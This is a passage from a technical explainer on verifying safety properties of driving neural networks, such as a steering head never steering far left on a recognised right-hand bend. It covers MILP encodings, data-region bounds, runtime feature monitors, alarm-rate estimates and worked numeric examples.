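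Their experiments used handwritten digits and the first ten classes of a German traffic-sign dataset, with the signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels to keep verification tractable. The table shows the traffic-sign networks, each with 256 inputs.

| Property | Network f | Specification network g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a sign, f assigns it to the same class | 3 hidden layers of 12, 43 outputs | 3 hidden layers of 5, 2 outputs | proved for all networks |
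| If an image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | 1 hidden layer of 10, 43 outputs | 1 hidden layer of 10, 256 outputs | counterexample every time |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | 3 hidden layers of 35, 43 outputs | 3 hidden layers of 35, 43 outputs | counterexample every time |

Of the digit tasks, one reached the 30-minute limit and the rest ended with a counterexample. Altogether, 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues had done nothing in training to make the properties hold. They ran everything on an ordinary laptop to show that the approach works, without trying to scale it up.

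They believe that the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the 50 proofs. There is another possibility to rule out in any such experiment. If g never answers yes, the first property is true of every network f, so a proof is worth little unless g also recognises real signs reliably. (Anyone who consults the paper should also know that its Theorem 1 says "satisfiable" where the argument requires "unsatisfiable".)

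The second property in the table is meant to exclude the absurd images that make verification from the pixels difficult. Its specification network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the property covers only images with a small reconstruction error. In the digit experiments, counterexamples found without this restriction were often random noise, while those found with it were much easier to recognise as digits.

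Size is the main obstacle to using a specification network with a steering network. Both networks start at the pixels, so verification can't leave out the early layers, and DeepDriving's images have about 230 times as many pixels as these traffic-sign images. Specification networks are most useful for small networks, or as an independent check on a characterizer's answers for recorded images.

### Conditions from image captions

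Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid labelling images for each condition by using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic", for example, is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

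A fitted map z = Mn + d connects another network to CLIP by predicting CLIP's vector z for an image from that network's feature vector n. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and the concept's direction. A specification can compare two strengths, for instance by requiring that wheels be more strongly present than ears whenever the network outputs "truck".

Their Theorem 1 states that the network satisfies a specification on a set of images exactly when the head satisfies it on the feature vectors of those images. Unlike Lemma 1, the theorem holds in both directions because it covers only vectors that images in the set produce. In practice, nobody can describe that set of vectors exactly for all realistic images, so Mangal and colleagues search within boxes built from recorded data. A counterexample in a box may again correspond to no image.

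The method was tested on ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes such as truck, car and plane. Its head is a single linear layer that takes in 512 values. The length of z cancels when two concepts are compared, so the whole problem becomes linear, and the solver took at most a few seconds per specification. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786).

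The solver was fast but produced few useful proofs. Mangal and colleagues selected only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images, but the solver still found violations in all but small regions. Of 21 small boxes for trucks and cars, only three had no violations for any comparison, and all three had shrunk to a single point. The team often traced the violations to noise in the boxes.

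The map can also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. ResNet18 misclassified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the photograph itself, but when the team mapped ResNet18's feature vector into CLIP's space, the result was again "ship". An input condition obtained this way can therefore miss the images that the network gets wrong, and characterizers carry the same risk.

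Mangal and colleagues mostly report results for specifications in which the network's answer is the condition and the concept is the consequence. A steering property reverses the two, and their method can also encode this. Before using the method for "the road bends right", an engineer would have to check that CLIP reliably distinguishes right-hand from left-hand bends. Mangal and colleagues restrict verification to concepts that CLIP represents well, and even among their 18 concepts, "text" did poorly for trucks.

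### Activation patterns as a condition

Instead of training a classifier, one can describe φ by which neurons are active. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, count how often each ReLU neuron is active for the training images of one class. Neurons active for at least a share δ of the images must be on, those active for at most a share 1 − δ must be off, and the rest are free. A solver handles such patterns easily because it does not have to decide whether the fixed neurons are on or off.

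The images that the pattern misses are a problem for a safety proof. In the test set, 967 of the 980 handwritten zeros followed the pattern for zero with δ = 1, as did 20 images of other digits. With δ = 0.99, only 775 zeros and one image of another digit followed it. The best verifiable patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. In a steering proof, the other 16% would be right-hand bends that the proof doesn't cover, so a characterizer with a deliberately low acceptance threshold seems the better choice.

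### Recent work on driving images

Later work has brought these ideas closer to driving, but none of the studies below proves a property of all right-hand bends. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* comes closest to specification networks on real footage. One network detects objects, another selects an action, and rules connect the labels "red light", "car in front", "stop" and "move forward". According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), the method compiles such rules into arithmetic circuits and joins the circuits and networks into one computational graph. The experiment uses 240 × 320 colour images, which are far larger than Xie and colleagues' traffic signs, but it tests whether small disturbances of a given image break rules that the networks satisfied before, which is a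 form of local robustness.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into scenarios, each with its own environmental condition and dataset. It replaces the perception network with a simple probabilistic model estimated from the dataset, and then bounds the whole system's probability of error as conditions change. The case studies are aircraft taxiing and a simulated model car with a laser scanner. The bound is useful for judging a system, but it doesn't rule out a bad output on any particular image.

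Parameshwaran and Wang use CARLA images and put an image generator in front of the controller, much like the taxiway benchmark described earlier. Their generator is the decoder of an autoencoder that compresses each image to a few numbers, eight in the example they plot. They group images by steering action, enclose each group in a convex region of the compressed space, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether every point in the region leads to the expected action.

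Their formal definition of these groups doesn't suit the steering property, because it groups images by the controller's own output. If the controller wrongly steers left on a right-hand bend, that image joins the "left" group and can't count against the controller in the "right" group. Labels from people or from a map would avoid this. The proof would still cover only images that the decoder can generate. Parameshwaran and Wang also have to assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output very little, ideally by about 1%.

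Ghalan and colleagues choose a much narrower input condition and state it exactly. They render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, for example, and consider every blend

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

This leaves the solver with one unknown per view instead of thousands of pixels. It let them verify whole networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. On the second road, where the condition covered 133 positions, verification took a few minutes for each combination of network and condition. An engineer could pick only positions on right-hand bends, but the proof would then hold only for those views and their blends, not for other bends.

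They also tried replacing the rendered fog with a standard formula for how fog dims and whitens an image. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Anyone who states φ through a generator or simulator should therefore compare how the steering network reacts to generated and real images, as well as checking that the images look alike.

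## Bounding the feature values and monitoring the bound

Under Lemma 1, the solver searches over all feature vectors, including many that no camera image produces. To exclude these, an engineer limits the search to a region of feature values. A smaller region makes a proof easier to find, but the proof then covers only images whose feature vectors lie inside the region, so the engineer also needs some assurance that the camera's images meet this condition.

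### A region that covers every image

Without any limit, the region consists of all lists of d real numbers, where d is the number of neurons in the cut layer. This assumes nothing about the images and is usually far too large for a proof to succeed. Lemma 2 in the Audi study by Cheng and colleagues replaces it with a sound region S, meaning a set that contains the feature vector of every possible input:

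The network is safe with respect to φ and ψ if there is no n in S for which h(n) = 1 and head(n) satisfies ψ.

The proof of Lemma 1 also applies here, because if an image violated the property, its feature vector would lie in S and the search would find it.

Engineers can compute S by abstract interpretation, which passes a simple description of all possible inputs through the network layer by layer, enlarging the described set wherever an exact description would be too complicated. The simplest description is one interval per neuron. Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, feed the neuron ReLU(0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1). The weighted sum ranges from −0.2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, to 0.6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the neuron's interval is [0, 0.6]. The analysis then uses the intervals from this layer to compute those of the next.

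The intervals soon become too wide. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Interval arithmetic assumes that all 256 inputs can take their worst values at once, so the weighted sum's interval is 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 times as wide as that of a single input. Even if the ReLU halves every interval, three such layers make the intervals about 260 times as wide. If the inputs vary independently, the standard deviation of one neuron's weighted sum is only 0.05 × √256 = 0.8 times that of a single input.

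*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes the toolbox that the Audi team later adapted. Its static analysis supports intervals and also octagons, which lose less precision because they bound the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. But even an exact S would be too large for most steering properties, since it would include the feature vectors of every permitted array of pixel values, including television static. The Audi team expects little from static analysis of camera networks without a proper input condition, whichever shape the tool uses. Computing S also requires analysing the whole encoder, which Lemma 1 had made unnecessary.

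### A region taken from recorded drives

The practical alternative is a data region S̃, which only has to contain the feature vectors of recorded images. An engineer runs the encoder on the recordings and stores, for example, the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The feature vector of an image of static lies outside this region unless its values happen to resemble those of a road image.

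S̃ may leave out the feature vectors of some images that the car will meet, so the proof uses assume-guarantee reasoning and holds only for vectors in S̃. The solver proves that no vector in S̃ satisfies both h(n) = 1 and ψ. On every frame, a monitor in the vehicle checks that the current feature vector lies in S̃. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm, and the proof doesn't apply to that frame. Otherwise, the network cannot output "far left" for a right-hand bend that the characterizer recognises.

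Cheng and colleagues consider such a monitor necessary even without a proof. Neurons near the output represent high-level features, so an unusually high or low value can mean that the recordings were incomplete or that the car has left its operational design domain.

The monitor has to enforce the same region that the solver searched. If an engineer widens the monitor's limits to reduce alarms, the solver must run again with the wider limits, or the car will accept vectors that the proof does not cover. The recordings should pass through the encoder exactly as it runs in the vehicle, because converting a network to lower numerical precision can shift its feature values slightly and move a vector close to a limit across it.

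The recorded drives should include every condition the car will meet. The toolbox measures this coverage, and its demonstration on the A9 motorway sorts images by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. These categories allow 72 combinations. Forty categories would allow far too many combinations to cover, so the tool counts pairs instead, such as "night" with "right-hand bend". Six photographs of the same location cover only 6 of the 72 combinations but 32 of the 57 pairs. For the next recording, the tool suggests a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane, which would add seven pairs. Covering pairs seems too weak a requirement for a property about right-hand bends, and collecting all 24 combinations that include such a bend would be feasible.

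Recordings from conditions the function was not designed for should be left out of the data region. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against the permitted approach paths for a landing system and found that only about 64% complied. They removed the others before training. If such images were included in a data region, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm in those conditions.

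Recordings on which the network made a mistake are harder to handle. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build their monitor only from images that the network classified correctly, because their experiments suggested that the monitor then misses fewer errors. In a steering proof, however, a recorded right-hand bend on which the network steers far left is a counterexample. Leaving it out could make the proof succeed even though the network has already failed, so the engineer should correct the network first.

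### Five feature vectors

Suppose the cut layer has two neurons, and five recorded images produce the feature vectors (n₁, n₂) = (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9). The smallest and largest values give the box

0.1 ≤ n₁ ≤ 1.0 and 0.2 ≤ n₂ ≤ 1.0.

The two neurons rise and fall together, but the box ignores this. Its corner (0.1, 1.0) combines the lowest n₁ with the highest n₂, which is unlike any of the recorded vectors. The differences n₂ − n₁ are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and −0.1, so the engineer can add

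−0.1 ≤ n₂ − n₁ ≤ 0.2.

| Corner of the box | n₂ − n₁ | With the difference constraint |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | stays |
| (0.1, 1.0) | 0.9 | removed |
| (1.0, 0.2) | −0.8 | removed |
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | stays |

The constraint removes a triangle at each of the two implausible corners and reduces the area by about two thirds, from 0.72 to 0.23. A proof that fails on the full box can succeed on this smaller region. For example, suppose the head computes the sideways offset as y = 4(n₂ − n₁) metres, and the property to prove is that y is always less than 2. The box includes the corner (0.1, 1.0), where y = 3.6, so the solver reports a counterexample. With the difference constraint, y cannot exceed 0.8, so the property holds throughout the region.

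In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues found that boxes alone were commonly too coarse for meaningful verification, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons in the layer. They don't report how much smaller this made the region or which proofs depended on the differences. The monitor still takes little computation, since 100 neurons require checking 200 limits on their values and another 198 on the differences.

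The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so adjacent neurons have no special relationship. An engineer could instead choose pairs whose values are strongly correlated in the recordings, since constraining their differences tightens the bound most. The weights can also make one neuron's values much larger than another's, and then a constraint on a weighted difference such as n₂ − 3n₁ may fit the data better. The solver can handle any such linear constraint.

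### Buffers, several boxes and richer shapes

The table compares other ways to build a region from the same five vectors. The last column gives how many limits the monitor stores for a layer of 100 neurons.

| Region | Area in the example | Limits for 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.72 | 200 |
| Box enlarged by 10% in each direction | 0.87 | 200 |
| Box with adjacent differences | 0.23 | 398 |
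| Octagon | 0.225 | 20,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.22 | 400 |

A buffer enlarges the region so that vectors just outside the recorded range don't raise an alarm. The simplest buffer adds the same percentage to every interval. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, instead calculates how much each neuron's value could change if the image, or the values at some earlier layer, changed slightly. For the neuron from the earlier example, which computes 2a − b, the region has to include the whole interval from 0.65 to 0.95 instead of just the recorded value of 0.8. The resulting monitor provably raises no alarm for any image that differs from a recorded one by no more than this slight change. Neurons that react more strongly to small changes get wider buffers. However, interval arithmetic overestimates these reactions over many layers, so it seems best to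 apply the small change only a few layers before the cut. Any buffer also adds vectors to the region, and the solver may find a counterexample among them.

Several small boxes can fit the data more closely than one large box. In the example, one box could hold the first three vectors and another the last two. But the solver has to search each box, and the gap between them can cause needless alarms. For example, the vector (0.7, 0.8) lies in neither box, even though it follows the same trend as the recorded vectors.

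The steering property concerns only right-hand bends, so an engineer could build S̃ from the recorded vectors with h(n) = 1 and have the vehicle check the region only when the characterizer outputs yes. The assume-guarantee argument still works, because every right-hand bend that the characterizer recognises is still checked. Left-hand bends, whose feature values probably differ most, would no longer enlarge the region. The drawbacks are that the car must run the characterizer and that fewer recordings remain for setting the limits.

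Octagons have 20,000 limits because they constrain every pair of neurons. In the example, bounding n₁ + n₂ also removes the corner (1.0, 1.0), but this hardly changes the area. The smallest convex region around the five vectors is a triangle with an area of 0.115. For 100 neurons, such a region would normally have far too many faces to compute, and most new vectors would fall outside it.

### How many alarms to expect

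Even if nothing about the road or the camera changes, some new images will produce values beyond the recorded ones. Suppose the n recorded vectors and one new vector are independent samples from the same distribution. For a given neuron, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new value exceeds all the recorded ones with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The same is true of the smallest value. The vector leaves the box if either happens for at least one of the d neurons, and the probability of "at least one" cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Therefore

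P(alarm) ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

With d = 100 and n = 20,000, the bound is about 1%. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate allows up to 18 alarms a minute. The 99 adjacent differences raise the number of monitored quantities to 199, which roughly doubles the bound to 2%, or 36 alarms a minute.

The true rate can be lower, because related neurons often leave their ranges on the same frame and the sum counts each of them separately. If the cut comes after a ReLU, a neuron that was at zero on at least one recorded image cannot fall below its lower limit. If this is true of every neuron, the bound for the box halves.

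Reducing the bound to one alarm an hour would take about 21.6 million independent samples for 100 neurons, because an hour contains 108,000 frames. A camera records that many frames in 200 hours, but they wouldn't be independent. If only one frame every ten seconds counted as a new sample, the recording would have to last 60,000 hours. A buffer can reduce alarms with far less data, but an engineer can't use this calculation to choose its width.

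Correlation between frames also undermines the figure of 1%. The 20,000 frames could come from a single eleven-minute drive, and counting one sample every ten seconds leaves about 67. With n = 67, the formula gives a bound of almost 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Correlation can also cluster the alarms, so that instead of 18 separate alarms in a minute, there may be one burst lasting 0.6 seconds and then several quiet minutes.

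Using the network's own training images can also make the alarm rate exceed its bound. The encoder adapted to these images during training, so their feature vectors may be more regular than those of new images, in which case the samples are no longer interchangeable. Using recordings that played no part in training avoids this problem.

The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. After the first snowfall or a camera replacement, the new vectors come from a different distribution, and the alarm rate can be anything up to 100%. Alarms are most useful in these conditions. The best way to estimate the ordinary alarm rate is to count alarms on complete drives that were not used to build the region, separately for each type of road and weather.

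### Measured rates

The measurement closest to a steering application comes from a laboratory race track, where Cheng monitored a network that generated waypoints from images. With the best ordinary monitor, 0.62% of images from normal conditions raised an alarm, which would be about 11 alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. Adding buffers for small changes reduced this to 0.125%, or about 2 a minute. Cheng regards even 1% as unacceptable for autonomous driving.

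Cheng reports that the monitor also raised alarms at a substantially higher rate when the team darkened the track, put ice on it or set up a construction site. The buffers left detection roughly unchanged. The study describes this evaluation as preliminary and gives no detection percentages, so it doesn't show what share of dangerous situations the monitor would detect. Some monitors had a 0% false-alarm rate but raised few alarms of any kind.

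Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which ReLU neurons in an image classifier were active for correctly classified training images. Their monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a chosen number of neurons. They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 test images, and the reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

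| Neurons that may differ | Alarms | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 41 |

The team emphasises that, with two neurons allowed to differ, nearly a third of the alarms flagged real errors. But the monitor raised few alarms at that setting and missed 84% of the errors. On German traffic signs, where the team monitored only the stop-sign class, allowing three neurons to differ cut alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58%, and just over half of the remaining alarms flagged real errors.

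An activation pattern records only whether each neuron is positive. Values of 0.1 and 1,000 produce the same pattern, so to prove a steering property, the solver still needs limits on the size of the features.

Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset, grouped the feature vectors of each class into clusters, and built one box per cluster. They then tested the classifiers on images from the other classes, for example digits that the network had never seen. On the digits, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms in a test with five known and five unknown classes. On traffic signs, fewer than 1,000 images per class were too few for stable boxes, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

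They also compared boxes with octagons on the digits. Boxes in four layers caught more unfamiliar images and caused fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This suggests trying several layers before a more complicated region in one layer when computing time is limited. It doesn't show that a box is the better shape, because the number of layers differed too.

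More recent monitors measure how far a vector lies outside the usual range. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many monitored values lie outside their intervals and raise an alarm when this score exceeds a chosen threshold. The table shows the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The rows are the classifiers' training datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets, "very different" images include digits and textures, while "similar" images are mostly photographs of other kinds of objects.

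| Familiar images | False alarms, very different images | False alarms, similar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 22.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 22.4% | 66.2% |

These results are competitive with other current methods, but at 30 frames a second even 20.1% means about 360 false alarms a minute. A car would need a much higher threshold, which would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes. An unfamiliar stretch of motorway also resembles the "similar" images more than a texture.

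*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) also counts neurons outside their usual ranges, but cuts off the extremes of each range so that a few odd recordings can't widen it. Cutting 1% from each end leaves each neuron outside its range on about 2% of normal images. If 100 neurons behaved independently, 87% of normal images would have at least one neuron outside its range. The method therefore has to tolerate some, and the paper suggests a threshold such as 10% of the neurons. On a transformer trained on everyday photographs, the method separated astronomical images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

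Such tolerance is incompatible with a proof over a box, because if 10 of 100 neurons may leave their intervals without an alarm, the car accepts vectors outside the region that the solver searched. Yahiaoui and colleagues also rescale their features by the length of the vector, which gives the region curved boundaries that linear constraints cannot describe exactly. An engineer can still use these scores as an additional warning alongside a strict check of S̃, which supports the proof.

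### What the vehicle does on an alarm

An alarm means the proof does not cover the current waypoint, which may still be correct. After an isolated alarm, the car could discard the new waypoint and continue towards the last accepted one. At 80 km/h it travels about 0.74 metres between frames, so a waypoint 20 metres ahead remains usable for a short time. It would be simpler to ignore isolated alarms and follow the new waypoints, but the car would be acting on outputs the proof does not cover.

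If the alarms continue, the old waypoint becomes useless. After half a second the car has travelled 11 metres, and the road ahead may have changed. Cheng mentions functional degradation and conservative manoeuvres as responses. In practice, the car could slow down, hand over to another driving system or to an attentive driver, or stop. The designers have to decide how long the car may continue on the old path and test the handover at realistic speeds.

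This is harder for a hot standby such as the Audi network. A snowstorm that disables the main system may also push the standby's features out of S̃, and then no other system can take over. The car would then need a response that doesn't require a new waypoint, such as braking gently along the last accepted path.

The car's response to an alarm also has to suit the alarm rate. One alarm every 27 seconds is tolerable if the car keeps its previous waypoint for one frame, but braking each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

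A car that runs the characterizer can also check the property directly, by rejecting any "far left" waypoint on a road that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend. This is a useful extra safeguard, but during an alarm the feature values are outside their recorded range, so the characterizer may be wrong as well. A map is a more independent check of the road's direction.

Alarms are also useful after the drive. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating frequent unseen activation patterns as a sign that driving conditions have shifted and the network may need an update. The car should save the images around each alarm so that someone can find the cause. Expanding the region to include those images' feature values would stop similar alarms but require a new proof.

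### Unfamiliar scenes inside the region

The monitor can fail to raise an alarm in a new scene, partly because a box contains combinations of feature values that never occurred together. In the example with five vectors, (0.1, 1.0) raises no alarm unless the monitor also checks the difference between the two values. This is less serious for the steering property, because the solver searched those combinations too.

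It is more dangerous when the encoder gives an unfamiliar image familiar feature values. Suppose snow covers a right-hand bend and old wheel tracks lead off to the left. The network may mistake the tracks for the road and produce the feature vector of an ordinary left-hand bend. The recordings include many left-hand bends, so the monitor raises no alarm. The characterizer outputs "no" for the same vector, and the head steers left. The car then leaves the road even though the proof about the head and the region is still correct.

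A tighter region wouldn't help here, because the feature vector is normal for a left-hand bend. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detection method in parallel for novelties that fall inside the boxes. That method should use information that the cut layer may have lost. For example, a map and a position estimate could reveal a right-hand bend that the characterizer missed.

Checks on the image itself can catch some changes in appearance. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues place two monitors before the network. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, and the other compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. A box monitor then checks the network's features. A car could use a similar arrangement, although an image of snow on a bright day might have ordinary values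 for all four properties.

A monitor can also use earlier layers. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added convolution layers to their monitor, it detected very different images better but, on CIFAR-100, detected similar ones worse. According to *TRIM* (2026), early layers are more informative than final ones for monitoring object detectors that use laser scanners. The strict check has to remain at the cut layer, where the proof starts, but a second monitor at an earlier layer could detect snow that the later features no longer show.

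The network's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical project in which the network classified some retinal images with at least 92% confidence, even though their activation patterns had never occurred in training. A steering network that returns only a waypoint and a heading doesn't provide a confidence score at all.

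## Running the check and reading its result

Given a head, a characterizer, a risk condition ψ and a data region S̃, an engineer can ask a solver whether S̃ contains a feature vector that the characterizer accepts and for which the head's output satisfies ψ. A MILP solver can answer this once every part is expressed as linear constraints.

### Writing the question as a MILP

The encoding takes five steps:

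1. Create one variable for each neuron of the cut layer. Together they form the feature vector n.
2. Add the limits of S̃: the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and any limits on differences.
3. Create a variable for each neuron of the head and tie it to the previous layer with constraints.
4. Do the same for the characterizer and require that it output yes.
5. Add the inequalities of ψ on the output variables.

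Weighted sums, limits and ψ are linear already, so only the ReLUs need a special construction. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and r the value that leaves it. Suppose z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. A variable t that may only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is active, and four inequalities do the rest:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·t,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − t).

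If t = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ z, and the second then forces r = z. If t = 0, the third becomes r ≤ 0, and the first then forces r = 0. The other upper limit, r ≤ u when t = 1 or r ≤ z − l when t = 0, excludes nothing because z lies between l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that these constraints match the ReLU exactly. The encoding is called big-M, after the large constant M that often replaces both u and −l.

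A decided neuron needs no t. If l ≥ 0, the engineer writes r = z, and if u ≤ 0, r = 0.

Batch normalization needs no whole-number variable either. In a finished network it computes

BN(z) = c·(z − m) + s, with c = g / √(v + ε),

where m and v are a mean and a variance stored during training, g and s are learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If this step follows a weighted sum, the two merge into one. For z = 2n₁ − n₂ with c = 2, m = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the merged sum is 4n₁ − 2n₂ − 0.5. If batch normalization follows a ReLU, it merges into the next layer's weighted sum instead. The engineer has to export the network in evaluation mode, since in training mode the mean and variance change with every batch of images. Running a few hundred recorded vectors through both the original head and the merged one will reveal most mistakes.

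The characterizer's yes is a single inequality if the characterizer is linear. If it has two outputs and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the exponentials seem to rule out a linear encoding. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, avoid them by comparing the scores before the softmax. "Yes is at least α times as probable as no" means the same as

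score(yes) ≥ score(no) + ln α.

If a characterizer should accept any input with at least a 30% probability of "yes", α is 3/7 and the condition is score(yes) ≥ score(no) − 0.85.

### Where the constants come from

The constants l and u must be true limits, or the encoding would leave out values that the head can produce. Interval arithmetic derives them from the limits of S̃ with little computation.

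Any wide enough constants are correct, but wider ones slow the solver down. A MILP solver starts by letting every t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a t with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with both. This procedure is called branch and bound.

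When t can be fractional, the relaxed problem allows r to be as high as u(z − l)/(u − l). For z = 0, l = −0.1 and u = 0.2, this maximum is about 0.07, close to the true value of 0. With l = −100 and u = 100, it is 50. A head whose neurons have such loose limits appears to allow almost any output, so the solver must branch many times before it can rule anything out.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u for each neuron, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds, most of it spent computing the limits.

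A linear-programming solver can tighten the limits by finding the smallest and largest z that the constraints so far permit. This takes longer than interval arithmetic, so Tjeng and colleagues use it only for neurons that interval arithmetic leaves undecided. They also found that adding the restrictions on the input only after computing the limits raised the average time from 3.5 to 58 seconds. For a steering head, this suggests computing the limits with the difference constraints and the requirement that the characterizer output yes already in place. The limits are then valid only for that property and that region.

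### The five vectors, continued

Suppose the head behind the two-neuron cut layer computes

a = ReLU(2n₁ − n₂),  b = ReLU(n₂ − n₁),  y = a − b,

where positive y now means steering right. The characterizer outputs "bends right" when n₁ + n₂ ≥ 1, and the risk condition "far left" is y ≤ −0.5. Three of the five recorded vectors count as right-hand bends: (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9). The head steers right on all of them, with y = 0.6, 0.4 and 1.1.

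The complete MILP over the box is short:

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Region | 0.1 ≤ n₁ ≤ 1.0, 0.2 ≤ n₂ ≤ 1.0 |
| Neuron a | a ≥ 0, a ≥ 2n₁ − n₂, a ≤ 1.8·t₁, a ≤ 2n₁ − n₂ + 0.8·(1 − t₁) |
| Neuron b | b ≥ 0, b ≥ n₂ − n₁, b ≤ 0.9·t₂, b ≤ n₂ − n₁ + 0.8·(1 − t₂) |
| Output | y = a − b |
| Characterizer says yes | n₁ + n₂ ≥ 1 |
| Risk condition | y ≤ −0.5 |
| Whole numbers | t₁ and t₂ are 0 or 1 |

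Interval arithmetic gives the first neuron a lower limit of 2 × 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.8 and an upper limit of 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8.

This problem has a solution at (0.1, 1.0), so the proof fails over the box. At that point, the first weighted sum is −0.8, so a = 0, and the second is 0.9, so b = 0.9 and y = −0.9. The sum n₁ + n₂ is 1.1, so the characterizer accepts the vector.

Adding the difference constraint −0.1 ≤ n₂ − n₁ ≤ 0.2 changes the result, and the new proof is short enough to check by hand. The first neuron is now decided, because

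2n₁ − n₂ = 0.5(n₁ + n₂) − 1.5(n₂ − n₁) ≥ 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

It is always active, so a = 2n₁ − n₂. Only b still has two cases. If b is inactive, then n₂ ≤ n₁ and

y = 2n₁ − n₂ = 0.5(n₁ + n₂) + 1.5(n₁ − n₂) ≥ 0.5.

If b is active, then

y = 3n₁ − 2n₂ = 0.5(n₁ + n₂) − 2.5(n₂ − n₁) ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In both cases y is at least 0, so "far left" is impossible. The minimum of 0 occurs at (0.4, 0.6), where a and b are both 0.2.

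The same vector is a counterexample to a stronger property, that the head never steers straight ahead on a right-hand bend. If "straight ahead" means −0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.1, the head steers straight at (0.4, 0.6), which the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend. One solution is to build the region only from the three recorded right-hand bends. Both neurons then lie between 0.6 and 1.0, with the same limits on the difference, and the lowest possible y is 0.2, at (0.6, 0.8). This also rules out "straight ahead", but the monitor would now raise an alarm on a new right-hand bend with the vector (0.5, 0.6).

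### Infeasible, feasible or out of time

If the solver reports that the MILP is infeasible, no vector in S̃ satisfies both conditions, and the property is proved for that region. Many verification tools call this successful result "unsatisfiable". Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition's specifications describe a counterexample, so the term means that none exists.

A mistake in the encoding can produce the same result. If two constraints accidentally contradict each other, the problem is infeasible whatever the network does. An engineer can test for this by removing the risk condition. The solver should then find a vector easily. The engineer can also weaken the risk condition, in the example from y ≤ −0.5 to y ≤ 0.5. The solver must then return a solution, because the recorded bend (0.8, 1.0) gives y = 0.4.

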